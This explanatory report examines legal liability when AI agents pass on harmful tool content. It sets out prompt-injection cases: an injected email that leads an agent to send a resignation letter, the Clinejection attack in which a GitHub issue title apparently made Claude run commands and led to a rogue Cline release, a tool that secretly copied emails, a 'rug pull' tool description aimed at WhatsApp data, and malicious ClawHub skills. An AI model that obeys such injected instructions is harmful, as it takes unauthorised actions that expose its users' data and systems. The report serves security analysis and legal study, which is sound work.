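# Who is responsible when an AI agent passes on harmful content from its tools

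## How harmful content travels through an agent, and how the law sorts those who carry it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it can call outside software, known as tools, and act on the results. Mailboxes, search engines and code repositories can all serve as tools, and much of what they return is text written by strangers. Some of that text is false or malicious. When an agent repeats it or acts on it, someone may lose money, private data or their reputation, and several companies will have handled the text along the way. Courts and legislatures have only recently begun to decide which of these companies should be responsible for the harm. They are starting mostly from older rules about newspapers, bookshops and telephone companies.

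### One request, step by step

Suppose a manager at a letting agency asks an agent to look into a local builder and email back a short summary. The request goes first to the orchestrator, the software that feeds text to the model and carries out the tool calls the model outputs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and agents in general use the same basic loop.

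The orchestrator first assembles a prompt, the text the model will receive. In Codex, the prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, some facts about the user's computer, and the user's message. Some of those tools come from outside tool providers, the companies or individuals who write or run them, so a provider's wording can enter the prompt before the agent uses the tool. A provider can also change its list of tools during a conversation.

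The model then produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it would request a web search for the builder's name. The model cannot run the search itself, so the orchestrator runs it, adds the results to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. If the model next requests one of the pages in the results, the orchestrator adds the text of that page too. The loop ends when the model produces a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls. Bolin points out that this message is often not the main product, because the agent may already have edited files on the user's machine. In the builder's case, it will already have sent an email.

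Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in 2024. Under MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the orchestrator keeps the full conversation, decides which tools may connect and handles the user's consent. (The standard calls it the "host", which means something different in internet law.) Each tool receives only the context it needs and has no view into the other tools. This protects privacy, but the search engine's operator, who is closest to the harmful content, cannot tell that the same agent can also open the manager's mailbox, and so knows least about the damage the content could do.

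| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | Requests that reach its own tool, and the content it returns | The tool's code and description, and any screening of content |
| Orchestrator | The full conversation, with every tool call and output | Which tools connect, which actions need approval, what goes into the logs |
| Model developer | The prompts, if it runs the model on its own servers | Training, including how readily the model follows instructions inside tool output |
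| Deployer (here, the letting agency) | Its own settings, and whatever logs the orchestrator supplies | Whether to use an agent, and which accounts and data the agent can reach |
| User (here, the manager) | The request, the final message and any requests for approval | The wording of the task, and the approvals |

One company can fill several of these rows. OpenAI, for example, makes Codex's orchestrator, its model and some of its tools. Saying that a company can "see" a conversation can mean only that its software processes the text, without anyone there reading it. OpenAI's servers receive Codex prompts, but customers can choose an arrangement under which, according to Bolin, the company does not retain their data.

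It is also not always clear who is responsible for containing a dangerous tool. The MCP design makes the orchestrator responsible for enforcing security boundaries, but Codex puts its sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a program can touch) only around its own command-line tool and leaves tools from MCP providers to enforce their own guardrails. The two positions are compatible, because a boundary between tools differs from a sandbox around one of them. Still, a provider and the people responsible for an orchestrator could each believe the other had dealt with the problem.

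IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media authority, lists model developers, system providers, tooling providers, deploying organisations and end users, and warns that having so many actors can diffuse accountability. It says the deploying organisation remains accountable and should use contracts to set out each party's obligations. A revision a few months later distinguishes platform providers from system providers and app developers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). But contracts between companies do little for the builder, who signed none of them.

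### Repeating and acting

The manager's search can go wrong in two different ways. The agent might repeat harmful content in its summary, such as a web page's false claim that the builder has a conviction for fraud. Or it might act on a stranger's instruction, such as one hidden in the page to forward the manager's recent emails to an outside address.

Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, sued over a Google AI search summary that wrongly identified him as a sex offender. Schneier's essay *AI and Liability* reported in June 2026 that the case was continuing in Ontario. Summaries like Google's rewrite their sources, so an error may come from a source page or from the rewriting, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which.

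A test that OpenAI ran on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas shows how an agent can act on harmful content. The company trained another model to search for attacks, and let it try each idea on a simulation of the agent and study the result before settling on a final version. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one attack found this way. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats it as authoritative and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

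A repeated accusation usually hurts an outsider, such as the builder, while an injected action often hurts the agent's own user. People who read the accusation at least have a chance to doubt it, but the user may find out about the action only afterwards.

They also call for different precautions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both a "source", a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An orchestrator can guard the sink by asking the user to confirm before any email goes out. That could have stopped the resignation letter, but it would not help the builder, because the harmful output in that case is the summary the manager requested.

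### Why a model can take content for an instruction

Prompt injection means placing text in material that an agent will process so that the model obeys that text as an instruction. The independent researcher Simon Willison proposed the term in September 2022, a few months after a company called Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that an attacker can plant instructions in content that an application will later retrieve, without having any access to the application itself.

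Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which someone types a command into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a surname. Programmers can now reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why language models have no equivalent defence. A model converts its whole prompt into tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of text, and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The orchestrator's rules, the manager's request and the builder's web page are all part of the same sequence.

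His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds a hidden command to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model receives it as more text, some of which is phrased as a command.

Developers try to mark the difference. Codex labels each item in its initial prompt with a role. System items carry the most weight, followed by developer, user and assistant items. In April 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed training models to rank a developer's rules above a user's request, and both above text from third parties. This makes attacks harder, but the ranking is a learned tendency, which Rijo calls "a preference, not a partition", and injections still get through in published tests.

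Filtering out suspicious phrases can miss attacks, because an attack can use any wording. One 2025 example that OpenAI reproduces looks like a routine office email about restructuring, with action items. Partway down is a claim that the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles. To catch the attack, a filter would have to detect that this claim is false, often without the facts needed to check it.

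David C concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using powers the outsider lacks. He doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness and recommends limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. One rule of thumb he favours is that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. An agent that had just opened a stranger's web page would then have no access to the manager's mailbox. OpenAI also thinks a complete solution unlikely, but it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would.

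Models' weakness to prompt injection has been public since 2022, so a company that builds agents would have a hard time claiming that an injection took it by surprise. But no company can promise a model that never follows injected text, and a rule that demanded one would in effect make the company an insurer. For liability, it is more useful to examine what the agent was able to do once the model had followed the injected text.

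### The telephone company, the bookshop and the newspaper

Long before there were AI agents, judges held people who passed on others' words to different standards depending on their role. A telephone company is a conduit, which transmits what others say without choosing or changing it, and it is very rarely liable for a caller's words. A newspaper is a publisher, which chooses what it prints and is liable for the people it quotes as if their words were its own. A bookshop is a distributor, which falls between the two and is liable for an unlawful book only if it knew, or should have known, what was inside.

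Much of this ordering depends on whether the carrier had a choice. A telephone company generally has to carry its customers' calls, so it makes no decision about any particular one. In *Anderson v New York Telephone Co*, a libel case about a subscriber's messages, a judge wrote an opinion favouring a draft rule under which a utility with a duty to transmit a message could do so, with certain exceptions, "even though it knows the message to be defamatory". A newspaper has no such duty and can leave a story out.

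Bookshops choose their stock, but they can't practically check every sentence in it. According to *Distributors*, a short online guide, the US Supreme Court held in *Smith v. California* that the law cannot expect a bookseller to read everything in the shop. A federal court in New York applied the same reasoning to an early online service in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (1991). CompuServe carried an electronic newsletter called Rumorville, and a competitor sued over statements in it. The newsletter's publisher uploaded each issue directly and subscribers could open it immediately, so CompuServe had no opportunity to review it first. The judge compared the service to a library, a bookshop or a newsstand. According to the passages of the ruling that Internet Library reproduces, CompuServe could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements, and the plaintiffs had no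 evidence that it did.

Under this scheme, a company that tried to check content could end up worse off than one that never checked. A New York state judge later treated Prodigy, a rival service, as a publisher because it had boasted that it screened messages on its forum. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 changed the law for online services that carry other people's content.

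An agent fits none of the three models well. A search tool that returns a page unaltered is somewhat like a bookshop. Schneier argues that AI summaries are more like a newspaper, because they put other people's words into new ones and so exercise editorial discretion. The argument has force, but an editor reads the copy, and no person reads most AI summaries before they appear. Checking content is also more feasible for an agent than it was for CompuServe, which could not look at Rumorville before its subscribers did. An orchestrator processes every word before the user sees it and could add an automatic check, though this would cost money and cause some delay. The check might well catch an instruction to forward emails, but it would be much less able to verify whether a particular builder has a criminal record.

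### Whoever repeats a libel

In defamation law, attributing a claim to someone else is a weaker defence than many people assume. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law excerpted in a Yale Law Tech (2021) handout, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if he had originally published it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, gives the traditional maxim as "Tale bearers are as bad as the tale makers." The *Restatement* has a separate rule for those who merely transmit a statement.

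Openly doubting a claim does not necessarily protect whoever repeats it either. In *Martin v. Wilson Publishing Co.* (1985), a Rhode Island newspaper reported a rumour that a local developer had committed arson, and added that some residents were stretching the facts. The court held that the report could still be defamatory. So beginning a summary with "according to one website" does not alone protect whoever is responsible for it.

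American law limits the rule by requiring a plaintiff to show that the publisher was at least negligent, whereas the older common law could hold someone liable who was wholly innocent. Many American courts also protect neutral news reports of accusations by reputable figures, following *Edwards v. National Audubon Society*, a 1977 appeals court decision. Buell argued in *Start Spreading the News* that this privilege had become too narrow, because charges from disreputable sources and websites now play a large part in public debate. The *Edwards* privilege would often not cover an agent that gathers claims from anywhere on the web, but Buell's broader version might protect it more often.

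The first difficulty with agents is identifying which person or company repeated the content, since nobody can sue a model. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot once promised a discount that the airline would not honour, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Schneier recalls that Air Canada lost and had to answer for the chatbot's words just as it would for its website. The company behind the chatbot was obvious in that dispute, but there are more candidates when a false statement comes from a stranger's page through one company's search tool and another company's model.

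### Knowledge, care and who pays

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Actual knowledge is awareness of the specific harmful item, as when a customer shows a bookseller the libellous page. Constructive knowledge is what a reasonable person in that position should have known. For example, someone who buys a nearly new bicycle for £20 in a car park should suspect that it is stolen. The two are easy to confuse: the Digital Media Law Project describes *Cubby* as requiring "first-hand knowledge", but the court's phrase, "had reason to know", is wider. The difference could decide a case about an agent, because every company in the business knows that poisoned web pages exist, but hardly any will know about a particular one.

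A carrier usually gains actual knowledge of harmful content through a complaint. In the English case *Godfrey v Demon*, an internet provider carried a defamatory posting and could have deleted it when the claimant asked. The claimant sought damages only for the period after 17 January 1997, by which time the provider knew of the problem. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a defendant who was not the author, editor or publisher had a defence if it took reasonable care and neither knew nor had reason to believe that it was contributing to a defamatory publication.

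Under notice-and-takedown, an intermediary keeps its protection from liability if it promptly removes an item after someone reports it, much as a supermarket might take a libellous card off its noticeboard when a shopper complains. Legislators often make this a condition of a safe harbour, a statutory protection from liability for those who meet its terms. The procedure suits items that stay in one place, such as a malicious tool in a public catalogue. It works less well for a summary that a model writes anew for each user, and it comes too late for an email that the agent has already sent.

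A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. For example, a shopkeeper who sees a spill on the floor should mop it up or put out a sign. Falling short of that standard is negligence. Strict liability can apply even when no one was careless, so if a defective kettle burns its owner, the manufacturer may have to pay however carefully it ran the factory.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that software has features of both a product and a service, and that the choice between strict liability and negligence often depends on how it is classified. They think that agents become more like services as they grow more autonomous, which would favour negligence. But they also note that users may be unable to spot or correct an agent's defects, which is a reason to hold the company that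 supplies the agent strictly liable.

One party can also be liable for a wrong that another commits, which lawyers call secondary liability. A restaurant may have to pay when its delivery driver injures a cyclist on the job, even if it hired and supervised the driver with care. Joint and several liability applies when more than one party causes the same harm. If two careless drivers collide and hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian can recover the whole loss from either driver, and the one who pays must then pursue the other for a share. If this rule applied to a chain of software companies, the injured person would not have to work out each company's share, and the remaining companies would bear the risk that one of them is bankrupt or can't be found.

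For each company around an agent, these rules reduce to three questions. Did it shape the content or only carry it? What did it know, or have reason to know, about this particular item and about the general danger? Given what it could see and control, what could it have done to prevent the harm, and how great a burden would that have been?

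## The Cline incident: from a GitHub issue to thousands of computers

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish a new version of its command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got a second agent, OpenClaw, without asking for it. The breach probably began weeks earlier, when a stranger put an instruction in the title of a bug report and an AI model followed it.

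### From the bug report to the release

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue", a public note that reports a bug or requests a feature. On 21 December 2025, the developers set up an agent to read each new issue and reply. It ran on Anthropic's language model, Claude, and its orchestrator was Claude Code Action, Anthropic's tool for running Claude inside GitHub's automation service.

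In *Clinejection* (2026), Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, says two of Cline's settings made this dangerous. One let any GitHub user trigger the agent, and the other let the agent run commands on the server. Because the issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt, a stranger could use it to tell Claude to install software that could do whatever its author wanted. When Khan tried this on a copy of the project, Claude ran the installation in every attempt.

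The agent could not publish anything itself, but it shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with an automated job that released a test version of Cline every night. Someone who controlled the agent could leave tampered files in the cache for the nightly job, which held publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for Cline's main releases, because the company published both versions under the same identities.

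One of these credentials was a token for npm, the public registry where programmers download JavaScript packages. The rogue release, version 2.3.0, matched the previous one except for an added line that made npm install OpenClaw as well.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-handling agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, through GitHub's reporting channel and by email |
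| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| 28 January | An account named "glthub-actions" opens an issue with an instruction in its title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token |
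| 10 February | Someone anonymous tells Khan they hold working Cline credentials, and he passes this on to the company |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 am Pacific time | The rogue release appears on npm |
| 17 February, 11:23 am | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 11:30 am | Cline marks version 2.3.0 as deprecated. It revokes the correct token the same day |

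Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms the date of the private report and admits that the company did not address it until Khan went public 39 days later. It also explains the mistake with the token. Cline had checked its work on an npm page that listed no active tokens, but that page did not show the leaked one.

### Eight hours and 4,000 downloads

The eight hours run from the bad version's release to its deprecation, and Cline's security advisory, listed in a vulnerability database as OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), gives both times. But deprecating a package only attaches a warning to it. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* reported that the bad version was still available from npm after Cline had flagged it.

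The figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. He works for StepSecurity, whose monitoring system flagged the release after 14 minutes. The number is plausible because another security company, Socket, put the package's normal traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, in a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. But the number of computers affected could be well below 4,000, since an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

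Sources also disagree about how much harm OpenClaw did once installed. It is a legitimate program, and Cline calls the payload benign. Likhith warns that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service with broad access to the machine, which would give an attacker a lasting foothold. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the installation did not set up or start that service. Plate's account fits the evidence better, because the added line only installed the program.

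The advisory rates the severity as low. Michael Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, thinks it should be as high as possible. The low rating fits the harm done, but his objection is reasonable given the access gained, since the same token could have delivered malware. *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), from Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, adds that the attack could have exposed the credentials for Cline's editor extension, which updates automatically for many of its users. A court awarding compensation would look mainly at the actual harm, which was small in this case.

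### What is known and what is inferred

Cline has admitted that its settings were dangerous, that it left the report unanswered and that it failed to cancel the token. It says an outsider used that token for the rogue release. Khan's test shows the attack could work, and there is also good evidence that someone attempted it. Bargury recovered the deleted issue of 28 January from a public archive of GitHub activity, with the help of a security tool built on Claude Code. The issue's author had closed it after five minutes and retitled it "user error".

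It is less certain that this issue led to the theft of the token. The attacker's script is gone, and Bargury could not recover it. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly jobs but wrote that the agent was only the most obvious way in. Cline describes what an attacker could have done through the agent but does not say that anyone did it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method of theft has not been publicly confirmed. The Hacker News presents the whole route as fact, though the evidence does not establish it. Still, the timing fits, and none of these accounts offers another explanation.

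The attacker's identity is also inferred. Bargury believes the person behind "glthub-actions" later published the rogue release, probably as a demonstration, because the same account had probed a test project that he says another company set up for bug hunters. That is possible, but demonstrating a flaw does not require installing software on strangers' computers.

Cline removed the agent on the day Khan disclosed the flaw, and only the use of the stolen token came later. Snyk therefore can't be quite right that the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure. The hostile issue appeared 12 days before Khan published, so the attacker did not get the idea from his article. The attacker may have got it from his testing, because Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test copy of the project had been public, and the hostile title closely resembled text he had tried there.

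### The three questions, link by link

GitHub has owned npm since 2020, so one company is responsible for two of the links below. Anthropic supplied both the model and the orchestrator.

| Link | Did it shape the content or only carry it? | What did it know? | What could it have done, and at what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue author | Wrote the instruction | Everything about the attack | Not attacked, at no cost |
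| GitHub | Carried the title unchanged, and ran the jobs and the shared cache | How the cache worked. There is no sign that its staff knew of Cline's flaw | Kept the caches of riskier jobs separate, at some cost in speed and disruption to other projects |
| Anthropic (model and orchestrator) | The model turned the title into a command, and the orchestrator ran it | The general danger, and from 17 January a specific report about its sample settings. There is no sign that it knew of Cline's agent | Published a safer sample, or blocked the riskiest combination of settings, at modest cost |
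| Cline (deployer) | Chose to feed strangers' text to an agent that could run any command | The specific flaw, from 1 January if anyone read the report and from 9 February in any case | Removed the agent, which took 30 minutes, and cancelled the right token |
| npm | Stored and delivered the package unchanged | Nothing specific before the release, as far as the published accounts show | Listed every active token in one place, or held back releases that arrived by an unusual route, at the cost of delaying some legitimate ones |
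| User | Installed the package | Nothing | Waited a few days before updating, at the cost of getting security fixes later |

According to Likhith, Cline's earlier releases had all used "trusted publishing", in which npm verifies that a package comes from the project's own automated build. Version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and lacked that proof, but npm accepted it because the token was still valid. Endor Labs also says the token bypassed trusted publishing, although Cline's advisory implies that the company adopted the system only after the attack. Either way, a registry that acts only on complaints would have acted too late to protect the first people who installed the release.

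Users could have protected themselves by waiting before installing new versions. StepSecurity sells a check that by default rejects any package version less than two days old, which would have blocked version 2.3.0. But it is hard to call someone careless for installing the newest version of a program from its official source, especially when keeping software up to date is such common security advice.

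### Did the unanswered report make Cline responsible?

Khan's report described this exact flaw in this agent. The published accounts don't make clear whether anyone at Cline read it in January. If nobody did, the company could argue that it lacked actual knowledge, but it would have a much harder time denying constructive knowledge. Khan had used both GitHub's private reporting channel for the project and the contact address on Cline's security page, and a company that invites reports of flaws can reasonably be expected to read them.

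There had also been a public warning in *PromptPwnd*, where Rein Daelman described the same general pattern a week after the Shai-Hulud 2.0 attack on npm packages in late November 2025. He called the setting that lets any user trigger Claude Code Action "extremely dangerous", and Cline switched it on a few weeks later.

Acting on the report would have taken little work. Google fixed a similar flaw in one of its own projects within four days of a private report from Daelman's company, Aikido. Cline fixed its flaw in half an hour once it was paying attention. Cline had raised $32 million from investors, so it was not a volunteer project with nobody to answer the post.

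The failure to cancel the token may be even more damaging. Cline knew from 9 February that its credentials might have leaked, and a day later Khan told it that someone claimed to have working ones. The misleading npm page partly excuses the first mistake, but it is a weaker excuse for telling Khan on 11 February that the job was complete, after a specific warning that it might not be. Khan quotes the company as later admitting that it should have investigated his warning more carefully.

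This part of the case also does not depend on whether the thief got the token through the prompt injection. Cline had decided to cancel a credential but failed to, which left it usable for another eight days.

### Did Anthropic make the mistake too easy?

Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* counted more than 12,000 public workflows that use Claude Code Action. By default, only people with permission to change a project's code can trigger it, but Cline chose to remove that restriction. Anthropic's safety documentation for the product, *Security* (2025), had labelled this option "RISKY" by 20 November, a month before Cline's agent existed. Anthropic advised using the option only where the agent had extremely limited permissions.

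Anthropic's manual warned about the option, but RyotaK (2026) found in *Poisoning Claude Code* that Anthropic's own sample configuration for sorting issues had it switched on. Many projects inherited the weakness from that sample, and Anthropic used the option in one of its own projects. The warning is a weaker defence when the company's own example contradicts it, and a developer in a hurry is more likely to copy the example than to read the manual.

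RyotaK argues that even using the agent as Anthropic recommended was unsafe, partly because the agent always needs a secret key to Anthropic's service and a stranger might trick it into revealing the key. He reported the problem on 17 January, 11 days before the hostile issue appeared on Cline's page. Anthropic responded, but ways around its repairs were still being found and fixed until April.

However, Cline's issue-sorting agent could run any command, while the one in Anthropic's own project was limited to a short list of operations. RyotaK calls Cline's configuration "similar" to the ones he reported, but does not say that Cline copied the sample. If Cline didn't copy it, the sample's faults have little to do with this theft. A user suing Anthropic would also have to prove that the prompt injection caused the theft, which a user suing Cline over the uncancelled token could avoid.

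Khan says GitHub also contributed when, in November 2025, it changed how it clears old cache files, which made this kind of tampering much faster. But the change applied to every project on the site, and most of them had not given strangers a way to run commands.

Anthropic probably deserves some of the blame for making a dangerous arrangement look normal. Cline deserves much more, because it had been warned about its own agent and could have ended the danger in half an hour without anyone's permission.

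### What the attacker's crime changes

If sued, any of these companies would blame the attacker. A deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the injury, and then the defendant does not have to pay. American lawyers call such an act a superseding cause.

The defence has a large exception. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime does not break the chain of causation if the defendant should have realised that its carelessness might give someone the opportunity to commit it. The same is true if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The decorator was liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

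Cancelling a leaked token is much like locking that door, because its only purpose is to stop someone from misusing the token. The attacker's crime would therefore be a poor defence for Cline, especially as Khan had described almost the same crime in advance. It would not help Cline that nobody had predicted OpenClaw, because courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm (here, unauthorised software on users' computers), not its exact details.

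A company that could foresee attacks in general is not always liable for a particular one, though. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema in Scotland and the flames damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owners were not liable, because they had not known that intruders were getting in and starting fires, and because the law does not generally require people to protect their neighbours from criminals. GitHub and npm could argue the same, since each knew that attacks happen but apparently had no warning of this one.

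Anthropic's position is more complicated. Its documentation shows that it foresaw this sort of attack, so the crime alone might not excuse it. But it could point to Cline's inaction. Under the *Restatement*, one party's failure to prevent harm does not usually excuse another whose carelessness created the danger, unless responsibility has passed entirely to the party that failed to act. By 17 February Cline knew about the flaw, had removed the agent and had taken on the job of replacing the credentials, so Anthropic would have a strong argument that the rogue release was Cline's responsibility alone. Its argument would be weaker for any harm that came directly from the original theft, because Cline may not yet have opened Khan's report when the theft happened.

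A user who overcame these obstacles would still need a loss that the law compensates. Many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm, and most users probably lost little more than the time it took to remove OpenClaw. If the release had carried destructive malware, the losses would have been far larger. The attacker would still have been the obvious person to sue, but none of the published accounts identifies the attacker. Under joint and several liability, a company found partly responsible could have to pay the attacker's share as well as its own.

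## A malicious email tool, and notice-and-takedown for tool registries

Cline was a legitimate company that an outsider attacked, but in September 2025 a security firm found an email tool for agents whose own developer appeared to be the thief. A thief is plainly liable, but he may be hard to find or unable to pay, so his victims may turn to the tool registry (the public catalogue that distributed the tool) or the company behind the orchestrator that ran it. Notice-and-takedown is an obvious model for registries because American copyright law has applied it to online services since 1998. However, it would mostly prevent new installations of a malicious tool and do little for people who already had it.

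### One added line

Postmark sends emails such as receipts and password resets on behalf of businesses. It had published an official MCP tool on GitHub so that agents could use the service, but not on npm, the registry that later carried the rogue Cline release. Someone else copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Postmark calls this impersonation and says it had nothing to do with the package.

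According to Koi, the firm that discovered the theft, 15 versions of the copy worked properly. Version 1.0.16 then added a line that secretly copied every email to an outside address by BCC. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public malware database, confirms the version number. The developer seemed to be a real software engineer in Paris with a history of legitimate projects, and the address used a domain that looked like another of his projects. He did not answer Koi's questions. The evidence points to him, though someone could have taken over his account.

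The Hacker News (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and version 1.0.16, the first harmful one, to 17 September, so its record of fifteen good versions was only about two days long.

The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads, while Koi reports 1,500 a week. Both can be right, since the package was only about ten days old when Koi published its findings on 25 September. Koi guessed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, at about 300 organisations, and that the thief was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. These estimates may be too high, because some people downloaded only the harmless versions and, as with Cline, downloads can outnumber users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* mentions 15,000 users, probably by mistake, since it also gives the figure of 300 organisations, which is a fifth of 1,500.

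Koi reported the package to npm, but the developer deleted it himself soon after Koi contacted him. The deletion prevented new downloads, but installed copies kept sending emails to the outside address until their users removed them.

The model generated a request to email a customer, the orchestrator passed it to the tool, and the tool's code added the extra recipient before reporting success. The theft did not involve prompt injection. If the orchestrator had asked the user to approve each email, the user would have seen only the customer's address. The full conversation usually gives an orchestrator the best view of what is happening, but here it contained no trace of the theft. The business using the agent had a better chance of noticing, because the hidden recipient should have appeared in its email logs, but few businesses would check those without a reason.

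### A tool that changes after approval

A tool provider can also change a tool's description, which the orchestrator puts into the model's prompt. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), by the Swiss security company Invariant Labs, demonstrated the danger five months before the Postmark case. The researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp tool and to a second tool that offered a random fact of the day. The user approved the second tool based on a harmless description. The next time that tool started, it supplied a new description that contained instructions for how the agent should use WhatsApp.

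The agent then sent the user's message history to an outside number. It did so without calling the fact tool, whose description alone was enough to influence the model. The user still had to approve the outgoing message, but the approval box showed a short greeting, with the stolen text out of sight to the right.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published a week earlier, calls such a change a "rug pull". It recommends pinning, in which the orchestrator accepts only the version of the tool that the user approved. The orchestrator can check this with a hash, a short string computed from the tool's code or description that changes if anyone edits that text.

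Missing a changed description is less excusable for an orchestrator than missing the line in postmark-mcp, because the orchestrator handles the description itself. With almost no effort, it could compare the new text with the approved text and ask the user for approval again if they differ. The apps that Invariant Labs looked at did not tell users when descriptions changed.

### Hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub

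OpenClaw, the agent that the rogue Cline release installed, has its own registry, called ClawHub. The registry offers "skills", which are packages of written instructions for the agent, often with scripts. At the start of February 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills then available and found that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. SC Media reported that all but six of these seemed to come from a single campaign. Bitdefender, another security company, found that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious.

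Many of these skills told the agent that it had to install another program before they would work. That program stole data from the user's computer. A person might have hesitated to install it, but an agent with permission to run commands could do so immediately.

OpenClaw responded that month by sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. ClawHub blocked downloads of any skill the service flagged as malicious, attached a warning to suspicious ones and rescanned everything daily. OpenClaw admitted that a clean scan did not mean a skill was safe, because a harmful instruction in ordinary language may not contain any known virus.

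Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub was not blocking between February and May. One contained 22 megabytes of padding, which can defeat scanners that skip large files. JFrog, another security company, had publicly described this skill in March, but ClawHub still offered it in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the five skills directly, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. A company that publishes a finding should therefore also send it to the registry, but one could fairly expect a registry to follow published research about its own listings.

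### What copyright law requires

Section 512(c) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects services that store material for their users. Congress wanted to balance the rights of copyright owners against the ways people use the internet, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*. The service doesn't have to search for infringing material, but it must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. The procedure has four main parts:

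1. **Notice.** The copyright owner writes to an agent whom the service has registered for this purpose. The notice identifies the work and the infringing copy, and states a good-faith belief that nobody has authorised the use. The sender also declares, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the owner.
2. **Removal.** The service must remove the copy "expeditiously", a word the Act does not define in hours or days. It must do the same without a notice if it knows of the infringement or of facts that make it apparent.
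3. **Counter-notice.** The service tells the uploader, who can swear that the removal was a mistake and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The service then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant reports having filed a lawsuit.
4. **Repeat infringers.** The service must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and must actually apply it. Cox, an American internet provider, lost its safe harbour for failing to do so.

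These are conditions for protection. *Copyright and DMCA Best Practices for Fediverse Operators*, a guide for people who run social networks, points out that a service may reject a notice it thinks is wrong. But if the service is mistaken, it loses the safe harbour for that item, so the cautious choice is usually to remove the item first.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 is stricter. It covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Act has no counter-notice procedure. Congress accepted a greater risk of wrongful removal because the harm from such an image grows quickly and is hard to undo, which is also true of the harm from stolen passwords.

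### Applying the steps to a malicious tool

The DMCA deals only with copyright. Postmark might have been able to send npm a valid copyright notice, because the package copied its code, but only if the code's licence did not allow the copying. The businesses whose emails leaked would have had no right to send one. Suppose Congress had written a similar procedure for malicious tools, and it had been in force in September 2025.

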